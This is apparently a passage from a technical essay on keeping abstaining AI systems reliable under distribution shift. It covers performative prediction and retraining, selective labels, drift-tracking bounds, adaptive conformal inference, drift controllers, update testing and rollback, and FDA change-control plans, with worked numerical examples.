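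The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* stresses that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge when one of the theorem's conditions fails. It may still converge in practice. The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't directly cover most current AI systems. Later work relaxes the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as reacting to a network's predictions rather than its parameters, and uses repeated retraining to try to find a stable network. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data from several earlier deployments instead of only the latest. They prove that this converges for a wider class of problems, and it also converged faster in their tests.

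The theorem also assumes that the operator knows the whole distribution $D(\theta_t)$. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that retraining gets the model within a distance $\delta$ of the stable one, and only if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below one half. Their bound on the sample size grows like $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^m$, where $m$ is the number of variables in each record. With ten variables, halving $\delta$ multiplies the sample size by 1,024. Real systems may need far fewer records than this, but each record has to include a correct answer.

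### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, but a different model might have a lower loss on its own data. The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it produces.

The stable and optimal models differ in the example of the biased coin, where the chance of heads is $1/2+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$ and the model predicts $1/2+\theta X$. The stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these are about 0.22 and 0.25. For a coin with $X=1$, the stable model predicts heads 72.2% of the time, which matches the true rate. The optimal model predicts 75%, while the true rate under it is 72.5%. Overstating the bias reduces error because it pushes the coin further from even odds, and a more lopsided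 coin is easier to predict. The gain is tiny here, with average squared error falling from 0.2006 to 0.2000. The models differ more when $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.35$, where the stable one has $\theta=0.15$ and the optimal one has $\theta=0.33$.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model is within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Stable and optimal models are therefore close together when the data react weakly to the model (small $\varepsilon$) and the loss curves sharply (large $\gamma$).

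Stability is more useful than optimality for coverage. Once the model is stable, new inputs come from the same distribution as the data the operator last trained on, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for selective classifiers requires. The operator would have to deliberately keep an optimal but unstable model in place, because ordinary retraining would change it. Part of that model's low loss may also come from steering people, which the operator of a cautious system might not want.

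### An illustration with one number

The following invented example is much simpler than any real system, but it shows how convergence affects coverage. Each input is a single number. The model stores the mean it last learned, $\theta$, and accepts inputs within 3 of it. Once deployed, it receives normally distributed inputs with mean $10+0.5\theta$ and standard deviation 1. The model starts with $\theta=10$, so its first inputs have a mean of 15.

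The middle columns of the table are for a system that relearns the mean from all its inputs after each deployment. The last column is for a system that learns only from the inputs it accepted.

| Deployment | Learned mean | Mean of the new inputs | Coverage, learning from all inputs | Coverage, learning from accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 69% | 25% |
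| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 96% | 70% |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 99% | 93% |

The stable mean is 20, because $10+0.5\times20=20$. If the loss is half the squared distance between an input and $\theta$, then $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.5. Each retraining therefore halves the distance between $\theta$ and 20.

If the inputs react more strongly, with a mean of $10+1.2\theta$, the ratio is 1.2 and the mean grows without limit. The learned mean goes from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7. The gap between it and the mean of the new inputs grows by 20% with each retraining, and the system accepts almost nothing at any point. Retraining more often would only make the mean grow faster.

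The system that learns only from accepted inputs also reaches 20 in the milder case, but later. It first accepts inputs at the near edge of the new distribution, and these pull its mean toward the rest. At the start it accepts only about 23 of every thousand inputs, so it has very little to learn from. If it had started at $\theta=4$, its first inputs would have had a mean of 12, and it would have accepted about one in 3.5 million, so in practice it would never have moved.

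Learning from all inputs is faster, and in the example one retraining raised coverage from 2% to 69%. But the example leaves out the work of checking answers. Keeping the safeguard requires first checking whether the system gets those inputs right.

### Why abstention withholds labels

The operator needs correct answers for the inputs that the system declined, but often there are none. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. It has every applicant's income and credit history, so it can tell that its applicants have changed, but not whether the ones it declined would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues give two similar cases. Judges learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release the defendant, and a hospital gets a definite diagnosis only for patients it tests.

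This is the problem of selective labels again, and it is worst for a conservative system, which declines the inputs least like its reference set. The system therefore gains new answers only for the kinds of input that already have plenty. As the world changes, it declines more of its inputs, which leaves a smaller share that retraining can use.

A system can abstain and still get a label if it passes the case to someone who knows the answer, such as a person who can see what an unusual image shows. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, malware detectors learned each month from the 400 apps they were least sure of, so the cases that called for abstention were also the ones used for learning. But someone had to label those apps. A loan officer who rejects an application that the system left undecided learns no more than the system did about whether the applicant would have repaid.

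### How far accepted-only training can go wrong

In the example with one number, training on accepted inputs only delayed the recovery. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that such training can have much worse effects, even if the model does not affect the inputs.

Their proof uses a small example. The input $x$ is either −1 or 1, and 90% of people have $x=-1$. Everyone has the positive label, which in lending would mean everyone repays. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which must lie between 0 and some maximum $B$. It computes the score $\theta x$, converts it to a probability of repayment with the logistic function, and accepts anyone whose score is at least zero.

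Trained on everybody, the model ends up at $\theta=0$. A higher value would improve its predictions for the 10% with $x=1$ but worsen them for the other 90%. At $\theta=0$, all scores are zero, so the model accepts everyone. If the operator instead starts with any $\theta$ above zero and trains only on accepted people, the model accepts only those with $x=1$, all of whom repay. The best fit to those records is $B$, the highest value allowed. The two procedures end up at opposite ends of the permitted range, and the distance between them, $B$, can be any size.

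If $B$ is 5, the model trained on accepted people predicts a 0.7% chance of repayment for each of the other 90%, although all of them would have repaid. Its coverage is 10% instead of 100%. Everyone it accepts repays, so nothing in its own data could reveal that it is rejecting people who would have repaid.

This example is artificial. A model with a second parameter for the overall repayment rate could have fitted everyone correctly, and an operator who started at exactly $\theta=0$ would have accepted everyone and stayed there. The example proves that training only on accepted applicants has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that lenders usually end up with errors this large.

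### A worst-case correction

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to use the declined cases without knowing their answers. It assumes that for each declined applicant, the operator knows limits $l$ and $u$ between which the chance of repayment must lie. Training then uses the true loss for accepted applicants and a pessimistic one for the others:

$$\bar\ell(x,\theta)=\ell(x,0,\theta)+\log\!\left(e^{\,l\Delta}+e^{\,u\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\ell(x,1,\theta)-\ell(x,0,\theta).$$

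$\Delta$ is the difference between the model's loss if the applicant would repay and its loss if the applicant would default. The logarithm smoothly approximates choosing the end of the interval that makes the loss larger, so $\bar\ell$ is never below the expected loss.

They then bound how far this procedure can stray from ordinary retraining with every label available. For logistic regression, one retraining differs by at most

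$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,E\big[(1-O)(u-l)\big],$$

where $O$ is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for declined ones, and $R$ is the largest size an input can have. The expectation is the share of applicants declined times the average width of their intervals. If a bank declines 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, it is 0.4. If the bank can narrow the intervals to a width of 0.1, it is 0.04.

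The errors from successive retrainings can add up. If $\kappa$ is the largest possible error from one retraining, the model's distance from the stable model is eventually no more than $\kappa/(1-\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)$. This bound is $2\kappa$ when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.5 and $10\kappa$ when it is 0.9. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the corrected procedure stays within this distance, but not that it settles on any one model.

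The limits come from applicants the bank accepted in the past. Suppose the chance of repayment can change by at most $L_x$ per unit of distance between two applicants. With $L_x=0.15$, someone 0.2 units away from a group that repays 90% of the time must have a chance between 87% and 93%. Someone 4 units away could have any chance from 30% to 100%. So the correction helps least with the applicants who are least like earlier ones, and a conservative system mostly declines these applicants.

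The bank also needs to know $L_x$, which it can't determine from accepted applicants alone because repayment might change abruptly just beyond the region where it lends. Experts could supply a cautious value. Otherwise the bank has to accept some applicants at random, including ones the model would decline. Valdrighi and colleagues estimated an upper limit for $L_x$ this way in their simulation, where the true value was 0.15. The estimate averaged 0.46 with 200 random acceptances, 0.29 with 2,000, and still 0.21 with 10,000.

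### The lending simulations

They tested the method on simulated applicants whose credit scores and repayment rates were based on American data from the credit scoring company FICO. In each of 400 rounds, a logistic regression model estimated how likely each of 100,000 applicants was to repay and accepted those at 50% or higher. Credit scores then rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, by more if the model had rated them highly. They also penalized the model for giving Black and white applicants different average scores.

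The benchmark was an "oracle" that retrained on everyone's true answers. The corrected method came close to the oracle's loss, and its final model was nearer to the oracle's than any alternative's was. Its intervals for declined applicants soon narrowed to a width of about 0.1 and reached 0.08 by the end. Training on accepted applicants alone left the model further from the oracle's, and Khorsandi and colleagues' approach of reusing data from earlier deployments performed almost identically. Three rounds of data from accepted applicants still lack the answers of those who were declined, just as one round does.

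A *doubly robust* estimator, a standard statistical tool for missing data, diverged. Valdrighi and colleagues suspect it did so because the estimator assumes every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance, and a fixed threshold gives many kinds no chance.

The method tolerated errors in $L_x$ fairly well. When the researchers used the estimate from 2,000 random acceptances, the final distance from the oracle's model rose from 0.21 to 0.36, but the loss rose by only 0.001. Halving $L_x$ reduced the distance to 0.16, although the guarantee may no longer hold if the value is too low. Distance from the stable model is an imperfect guide to performance. When credit scores reacted more strongly to the model, another method for selective labels matched the oracle's performance, although its model stayed further from the oracle's.

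The simulation is a favorable test of the correction because applicants differ only in credit score and race, and repayment changes smoothly with the score. Pessimism about the declined applicants was also justified, since by the end they had only about a 16–24% chance of repaying. A system that declines inputs because they are new may be wrong to be pessimistic, and it may have accepted no similar cases that would reveal the mistake. The experiments therefore support the correction for people just below a lending threshold, but are weaker evidence for kinds of input the system has never accepted.

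### Tracking a target that keeps moving

In performative prediction, a given model always produces the same distribution, so the data stop changing once the model does. That assumption fails if other AI systems or other outside factors keep changing the inputs. An older line of theory covers how well any learner can track a target that keeps changing.

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, introduce the problem with Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years and woke to find his knowledge out of date. In their version, he wakes from time to time, judges one case, learns the right answer and goes back to sleep. They ask how long he can sleep between cases before his knowledge becomes too outdated.

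A learner in this position must choose how many past examples to use. Old examples mislead it because the right answers have since changed, while recent ones are reliable but too few to determine the rule. Let $\Delta$ now be the drift, the share of inputs whose correct answer changes between one labeled example and the next, and let $d$ be the VC dimension of the family of rules. If the learner uses the last $m$ examples, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the old data add an error of about $m\Delta$ and the shortage of data adds about $d/m$. The sum is smallest at $m=\sqrt{d/\Delta}$, where the error is of order $\sqrt{d\Delta}$.

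Helmbold and Long's algorithm does almost exactly this. It ignores all examples before a certain point and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest remaining ones. Helmbold and Long also prove that for some common families of rules, no algorithm can do much better, even with unlimited computing power. For these families, a learner can keep its error at $e$ only if the drift is at most a constant times $e^2/d$.

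Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, give an explicit limit for linear classifiers with $n$ input features. No learner can guarantee an error of at most $e$ if the drift, meaning the share of inputs whose right answer changes, reaches about $54.6\,e^2/n$ per labeled example. With 100 features and a target error of 1%, the limit is 0.0055% of inputs per labeled example. If the right answers change steadily for 5% of inputs each quarter, an operator with fewer than about 920 labels a quarter can't guarantee a 1% error by any method. For an error of 0.5%, the figure is about 3,700 labels.

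These numbers are lower bounds, so 920 labels may not be enough to achieve 1%. The labels must also come from a random sample of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. But the proof is for the worst possible sequence of changes, and real drift may be easier to follow.

Errors in the labels make tracking harder. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the current bounds. If an adversary may corrupt the labels, the unavoidable extra error grows with the cube root of $d\Delta$ instead of the square root, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels instead of four. If each label is instead wrong with a probability capped below one half, the square root applies again in principle. But Ma and colleagues give evidence, based on an unproven conjecture about computation, that even in this case no fast algorithm for linear classifiers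 can beat the cube root of the drift.

Another practical difficulty is that the best number of past examples to use depends on the drift, which operators don't know. According to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), earlier methods either required knowing the drift in advance or needed several samples from each moment to estimate it. Hanneke and colleagues' method avoids both requirements by adding older examples for as long as some rule still fits the whole set well.

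*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for labels from several unreliable sources, such as simple programs that vote on each item. The method estimates how often the sources agree over windows of different lengths and uses the differences between these estimates to choose a length. One term of the error bound shrinks as the window grows, and another adds up the drift inside the window. With ten sources, 95% confidence and a drift of one in a million per item, the bound is 0.118 for a window of 1,500 items, 0.107 for 3,000 and 0.122 for 6,000. An adaptive window gets an operator close to the best of these, but it can't remove the error that remains at the best length.

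### A steady push from other systems

Suppose the system in the one-number example has reached the stable mean of 20 and accepts 99.7% of its inputs. Other AI systems then start to raise the mean of its inputs by 1.5 between one deployment and the next, while the inputs still react to the system's learned mean as before.

| Deployment after the push begins | Coverage, learning from all inputs | Coverage, learning from accepted inputs |
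|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 77% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 55% |
| 4 | 57% | 38% |
| 5 | 54% | 26% |
| 6 | 52% | 17% |
| Eventually | 50% | 0% |

The system retrained on all inputs settles into a constant lag, while the one retrained only on the inputs it accepts keeps falling further behind. Its threshold limits how fast it can learn, because every input it accepts is within 3 of its old mean and so its new mean can never rise by as much as 3. To keep pace, the mean would have to rise by exactly 3 each time, half to match the push and half to match the reaction to its own movement.

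Retraining twice as often halves the push between deployments to 0.75. Coverage then settles at 93% for the first system and about 91% for the second, so frequent retraining nearly removes the difference between them. Retraining half as often doubles the push to 3, and even the system that learns from all its inputs ends up accepting only about one in a thousand of them. The reaction to the system's own model is the same in all these cases, but the inputs shift further before the operator deploys the next model when retraining is less frequent.

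### Models that are replaced every few months

Developers of the largest AI models now release new versions every few months, and newer versions tend to handle a wider range of inputs. An operator might therefore be able to switch to the latest model instead of retraining. This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, that renewal can't keep up with the shift.

Ma and colleagues point out that developers train language models on snapshots of websites that keep changing, while users need the models to handle recent news, facts and programming interfaces. Training on a newer snapshot helps because it updates the model on many changes at once, including those that other AI systems caused.

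Wider generalization may help even more. In the example with one number, suppose a better model justified accepting inputs within 5 of the learned mean instead of 3. Coverage would be 50% instead of 2% at the first deployment, and 99% at the second. Wider generalization would also raise the limit on how fast a system can learn from accepted inputs.

Even if a retrained model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly, it doesn't increase a conservative system's coverage until the operator has evidence that it would. Each retraining also makes some old evidence obsolete, because tests of the previous model don't establish how the new one behaves.

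Suppose developers release a model every three months, trained on data up to the day of release, and an operator needs six months to test and approve each one. If the operator tests one model at a time, the model in use is always between six and twelve months out of date. Testing two at once, at twice the cost, reduces this to between six and nine months. Once testing is the slower step, faster releases don't help much. Even with weekly releases, the model in use would never be less than six months out of date. An operator who can get a series of updates approved in advance waits less.

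Replacing a model with a new one may also change the inputs more than retraining does. Under Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, the data can shift in proportion to the change in the model, and switching to a new generation may change the model much more than refitting it to last quarter's records. If many companies adopt the same release in the same month, each also receives inputs changed by the others' new systems.

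The time needed for testing depends mostly on how soon the right answer is known. A program written by an AI system passes or fails its tests within minutes, so a software company could recheck a new model overnight, and the objection is strong for such work. A bank checking a new model's predictions about two-year loans has to wait two years for the complete answer, or settle for early signs such as missed payments. After two years, the model will have had several successors, and the applicants may have changed again.

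## Updating thresholds and models during operation

Periodic retraining leaves a system unchanged between versions, so it becomes outdated if its inputs change. *Online updating* adjusts a model or its abstention threshold continuously during use. It can respond to a shift within a few dozen cases, but nobody reviews most of the changes it makes.

### Prediction sets

Some systems represent uncertainty by giving a *prediction set*, a list or range that should include the correct answer, instead of a single answer. Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in the hospital, and 90% of its past predictions were within two days of the actual stay. If it predicts five days for a new patient, the prediction set is three to seven days.

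*Conformal inference* methods build such sets from a model's past errors. If the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely, the set includes the correct answer about 90% of the time, however poor the model is. A shift breaks that assumption. If hospitals start discharging patients earlier because an AI system recommends it, the model's old errors no longer indicate how wide the sets should be.

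Statisticians call the share of sets that include the correct answer "coverage", which differs from the coverage of a conservative system. Using the *miss rate*, the share of sets that leave out the correct answer, avoids confusing the two.

### Widening the sets after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width of the sets after every case. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the setting for case $t$. The set is as wide as it would have had to be to include the correct answer in a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past cases, so a lower $\alpha_t$ means a wider set. When the correct answer arrives, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise. The next setting is

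$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès use $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$ in their experiments. A miss then lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so one miss in ten cases leaves it where it started.

They prove that after any number of cases $T$,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

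If the setting starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 1,000 cases, the miss rate could still be 18 percentage points from its target. After 10,000, it must be within 1.8 points, and after 100,000, within 0.2.

The proof also implies a tighter limit on excess misses. Once the setting falls below zero, the method returns every possible answer and can't miss, so the setting never falls below $-\gamma$. The number of misses can therefore exceed the target by at most $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 21, so the first 1,000 cases can include at most 121 misses. The larger limit of 181 applies when the sets are too wide and miss too rarely.

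The proof holds regardless of where the inputs come from. They may depend on the system's earlier answers, or other AI systems may produce them. This guarantee does not require the model's effect on its inputs to be weak, which Perdomo and colleagues had to assume to prove that retraining converges.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, using a model that they refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. It did well on all 12 stocks. They show four in detail, which they chose because a version with a fixed setting clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed version's prediction sets missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's miss rate stayed near its 10% target. In a second test, the method predicted votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 counties in 2020, with the eastern counties reporting first. The miss rate jumped whenever a new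 time zone began to report under the fixed version, but not under the adaptive one.

A larger step size tracks drift faster but makes the setting less stable. In a simplified model of drift, Gibbs and Candès find that the step should grow with the square root of the drift. By their formula, a step of 0.005 is suitable when the ideal setting moves by one percentage point every 800 cases. If it moved that far every eight cases, the step should be 0.05. With that step, however, three misses in a row would take the setting from 0.1 to below zero, and the method would return every possible answer.

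### What the average leaves out

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of cases. Suppose a method misses for 82% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 2% of all other patients. Its average miss rate is 10%, which meets the target even though its sets are nearly useless for that group.

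The method can also meet its target by returning uninformative sets. Suppose the inputs become so unfamiliar that every limited set misses. Each miss pushes the setting below zero, and the method then returns every possible answer for the next nine cases, which brings the setting back to zero. The next limited set also misses, and the cycle repeats. The miss rate is then exactly the 10% target. A conservative system that abstained whenever the set contained every possible answer would have a coverage of 10% and a selective risk of 100%.

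The same problem arises in less extreme cases. If a system acts only when its set contains a single answer, all the misses might occur in those cases. With a miss rate of 10%, a system that acts on 40% of inputs could have a selective risk as high as 25%. This is possible because the guarantee limits the error rate over all inputs, while a conservative system needs a limit on the error rate over the inputs it accepts.

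Abstaining also makes the setting less conservative. An unlimited set counts as a hit whatever the correct answer is, so each abstention makes the next set slightly narrower. Nine abstentions undo the effect of one miss, even though the system has learned nothing from them about the new inputs.

For all other sets, the update needs the correct answer after each case. Stock prices and county results arrive quickly, but the outcome of a two-year loan may not be known for two years. Gibbs and Candès list answers that arrive late or in large batches as open problems. With selective labels, some answers never arrive.

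### Fixing the error rate or fixing the coverage

Changing a threshold during operation can hold either selective risk or coverage steady, but the other then varies. Herzog and colleagues came close to holding coverage steady by setting malware detectors' thresholds each month to target a quota of 400 referrals.

Suppose again that a model gets 2% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar inputs wrong, but its score now separates the two groups perfectly. The model accepts familiar inputs first, then as many unfamiliar ones as the rule allows.

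| Familiar share of inputs | Coverage if selective risk stays at 5% | Selective risk if coverage stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 70% | 76% | 10% |
| 50% | 54% | 19% |

Only the middle column describes a system that stays conservative. But the rule that fixes coverage is much easier to run because it needs no labels. An operator with too few labels may therefore end up fixing coverage unintentionally, for example by resetting the threshold whenever reviewers have too many cases.

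An operator could set both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage, but there may be no threshold that meets both. In the last row, accepting 60% of inputs already gives a selective risk of 8%. When no threshold meets both targets, the operator has to change the model, find more reviewers or give up one of the targets.

### Choosing among several responses

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller, Drift2Act, that automates this choice. It can do nothing, recalibrate its confidence scores, adapt the model to recent unlabeled inputs, request labels, retrain, return to an earlier version, or abstain and pass cases to people. Drift2Act compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 from the start of deployment and estimates what kind of shift has occurred. For instance, it gives more weight to requesting labels and retraining if the correct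 answers seem to have changed, and to adaptation if only the inputs seem to have changed.

A *risk certificate* limits what the controller may do. The controller requests labels for a random sample of the last 1,024 inputs old enough for their labels to be available. It adds a margin for sampling error to the sample's error rate to get an upper limit on the error rate across all 1,024 inputs. If this limit is 20% or less, the system keeps answering and the controller picks a response that uses few resources. If it is higher, the system abstains and the controller schedules a return to an earlier version or a retraining.

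The researchers tested the controller on three streams of images. One of them, Camelyon17, contains images of tissue samples from several hospitals. The controller could request up to 3,000 labels, and each label arrived 50 steps after its input.

| Method on Camelyon17 | Steps with error above 20% | Steps to recover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Abstain when confidence is low | 14 | 160 | 9.8 |
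| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Adapt at every step | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Controller without certificate | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Controller with certificate | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

Abstention alone worked poorly because it did not repair the model. Recovery also depended on how many labels were available and how quickly they arrived. With 1,000 labels instead of 3,000, the full controller took 86 steps to recover and exceeded the limit twice. When labels took 100 steps to arrive, it took 78 steps to recover.

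These results are weaker evidence than they look. For methods that abstain, the error rate is the selective risk, which counts only the cases they answer. Lamaakal and colleagues don't report coverage, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from declining more cases. The reported costs are also hard to interpret. Adapting the model is listed at one unit a step, but the total for adapting at every step was 58 units on a stream where recovery alone took 74 steps. Either the researchers rescaled the totals or some of the figures are wrong.

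By the published formula, a certificate needs about 180 labels at the first step and about 370 at the thousandth, even if the model makes no errors. The controller requests at most 64 labels at a time. If the model had all 64 right, the margin would still be at least 0.30, which is above the limit of 0.20. The controller probably combined labels from several requests, because otherwise it would have abstained all the time, and it intervened needlessly in only 10% of steps.

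A certificate also describes the recent past, so it can lag behind a sudden change. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 50%, the average error rate over the last 1,024 inputs wouldn't pass 20% until about 341 of them came from after the jump. The proof also requires a random sample of all recent inputs, including declined ones. Labeling only the most doubtful cases, or only the accepted ones, would make the limit unreliable. Lamaakal and colleagues suggest reserving a small part of the budget for random checks.

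### Deciding whether an update helps

An update that improves a model on one group of inputs can make it less accurate on the next. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers combined a common update, which recalculates the model's internal averages from incoming images, with predictions on mirrored copies. This combination worked well when the four styles arrived mixed together or one after another. When the images arrived grouped by what they depicted, accuracy fell to 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model.

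The PORTAL controller uses labels to choose between the unchanged model and its possible updates. Every version first makes predictions for a batch of images, so each label can score all of them. Only images on which the versions disagree can show which is better, and the controller picks the images most likely to change its choice. It stops when the remaining labels couldn't change the winner, or when the possible gain is worth less than the cost of another label. On the images grouped by subject, it reached 51.3%.

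Stopping early saved many labels. In one comparison on PACS, PORTAL used 140 labels and reached 59.35% accuracy, while a rule that continued until it reached high confidence used 393 and reached 59.39%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the idea, which adopt an update only when results on the labeled images favor it. The table compares these versions with adopting every update.

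| Benchmark | Change in accuracy if always adopted | Change if adopted selectively |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | −11.3 points | −0.4 points |
| PACS | −5.8 points | +2.3 points |
| ImageNet-C | +1.4 points | +0.6 points |

Checking each update prevented most of the harm on VLCS and turned a loss into a gain on PACS. On ImageNet-C, where updates usually helped, checking lost more than half of the benefit. An operator who must avoid harmful updates will also reject some useful ones.

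After using the labels to choose between versions, the researchers also used them to train a new version for later batches. With 393 labels in total, this raised accuracy on PACS to 72.6%, from 59.7% under the best fixed update. Choosing between versions required only about 71 of those labels.

Small differences between versions remain hard to detect. In tests with two good versions, 75 random labels still left a 24–39% chance of picking the worse one. A system that updates often can't use hundreds of labels for each update, so it will accept some harmful updates.

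Old labels can also mislead the controller. Zhang and colleagues simulated concept shift by reversing which answers were correct while leaving the models' predictions unchanged. A controller that weighted all its past labels equally did not acquire new ones, and accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Giving less weight to older labels brought accuracy back to 68%.

PORTAL can choose the version that makes the fewest mistakes, but every version it compares answers every input. It doesn't identify inputs that are too unfamiliar for all of the versions, which a conservative system also needs to do.

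### Small steps that add up

A long series of updates may be unsafe even if each one looks safe. Suppose a bank approves a lending system for loans of up to $10,000. The system accepts any application for up to 5% more than the largest loan in its reference set. At the end of each month, it adds the loans it accepted to that set, and some applicants always ask for the maximum.

| Month | Largest loan accepted |
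|---|---|
| 1 | $10,500 |
| 12 | $17,959 |
| 24 | $32,251 |
| 36 | $57,918 |

Each loan is within 5% of one the system had already accepted, but the first version would have refused nearly all of them. A manager who compared each month's version with the previous one would see only a small change. If these are two-year loans, the bank is lending over $32,000 by the time it has complete results for loans of $10,500.

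Self-induced shift could drive this process. Applicants learn what the system approved last month and ask for slightly more, and the system then treats the larger requests as familiar. In the earlier one-number example, the system that learned only from accepted inputs moved its mean from 10 to 20 this way, without anyone checking an answer.

The larger loans may be sound, in which case the higher coverage is a real gain, but it is a mistake to treat the system's acceptance of a case as evidence that the case was safe. If the bank added only loans that borrowers had fully repaid, the limit would stay at $10,500 for two years and then rise to $11,025. This would keep the safeguard but be far too slow if most applicants soon want $30,000. The example therefore supports the fourth premise for systems whose answers take a long time to check. If the correct answer is available within a day, a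 system could take the same 5% steps daily and still check each one.

### Mistaken and malicious feedback

Online updating depends on feedback, which may be wrong. Suppose an operator uses Gibbs and Candès's method with a target of 10%, but reviewers notice only half of the misses. The method keeps the *reported* miss rate at 10%, so the true rate settles near 20%. If reviewers instead report misses that didn't occur, the prediction sets become wider than necessary and the system abstains more often.

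More feedback doesn't help if the errors all lean the same way. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the chance of choosing the worse of two versions from $m$ labels. If the better version's true advantage is $\Delta$, the bias in the labeled sample is $b$ and the standard deviation of the difference on one input is $\sigma$, the chance is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt m\,(\Delta+b)}{\sigma}\right),$$

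where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose one version is 5 points more accurate, but the labeled inputs come mostly from cases where it does badly, so it appears 3 points less accurate. With $\sigma=0.5$, the chances are as follows.

| Labels | Fair sample | Biased sample |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 62% |
| 100 | 16% | 73% |
| 400 | 2% | 88% |

If a biased sample favors the wrong version of a system, more labels from that sample make choosing that version more likely. The sample may be biased in this way when a conservative system gets labels only for the inputs it accepts, because those inputs favor versions that do well on familiar cases.

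Someone might also corrupt the feedback deliberately. In the lending example, a fraudster could take out a series of loans, each slightly larger than the last, and repay the early ones to move the boundary toward the amount they intend to steal. No single application would look unusual. Such an attack takes less time when the system learns faster from its users, which also leaves the operator less time to notice it.

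### Test sets, limits and rollback

Operators can limit these risks by testing every update on a fixed set of cases with reliable answers and keeping that set unaffected by ordinary use. They should compare the results with those of the first approved version. If each update only has to come within half a percentage point of the previous one's accuracy, 24 updates could lower accuracy by 12 points without any of them failing the test.

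A fixed test set contains only old kinds of case, so it can show that an update has damaged existing abilities but not that the system is ready for new inputs. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose an update may go live if it gets at most 5% of 500 test cases wrong. An update with a true error rate of 6% has about a 20% chance of passing by luck. If an operator tries five such updates with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three.

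A limit on total change addresses gradual widening. The bank could require new approval before the system makes any loan above $15,000, however many small steps led there. The system would reach that point on its ninth monthly update. But the limit also restricts how far the system can follow its inputs. If the system that stores a mean started at 10 and could not move past 15, its coverage would stay at 69% instead of reaching 99.7%.

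If an update is harmful, the operator can *roll back* to an earlier version, which is quick if they have kept the old versions and a record of what changed. However, rolling back the model doesn't return the world to its earlier state. If the same system went back from a mean of 20 to its original 10, it would at first accept almost nothing. Even after people had reacted to the old version, its coverage would be only 2%. Rollback restores the safeguard but loses the coverage that the updates had gained.

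The harm may also appear late. When Zhang and colleagues compared keeping an update with undoing it, keeping it raised accuracy by 0.23 points on the current batch but lowered it by 0.20 points on the next. An operator who tested the update only on the current batch would have kept it.

### Updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to market a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes that FDA authorized in the plan without filing a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to August 18, 2025, and which followed a December 2024 version.

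That earlier version recommended that a plan have three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, an account of how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* notes that a plan can cover changes to a device that reached the market by any of the agency's main routes.

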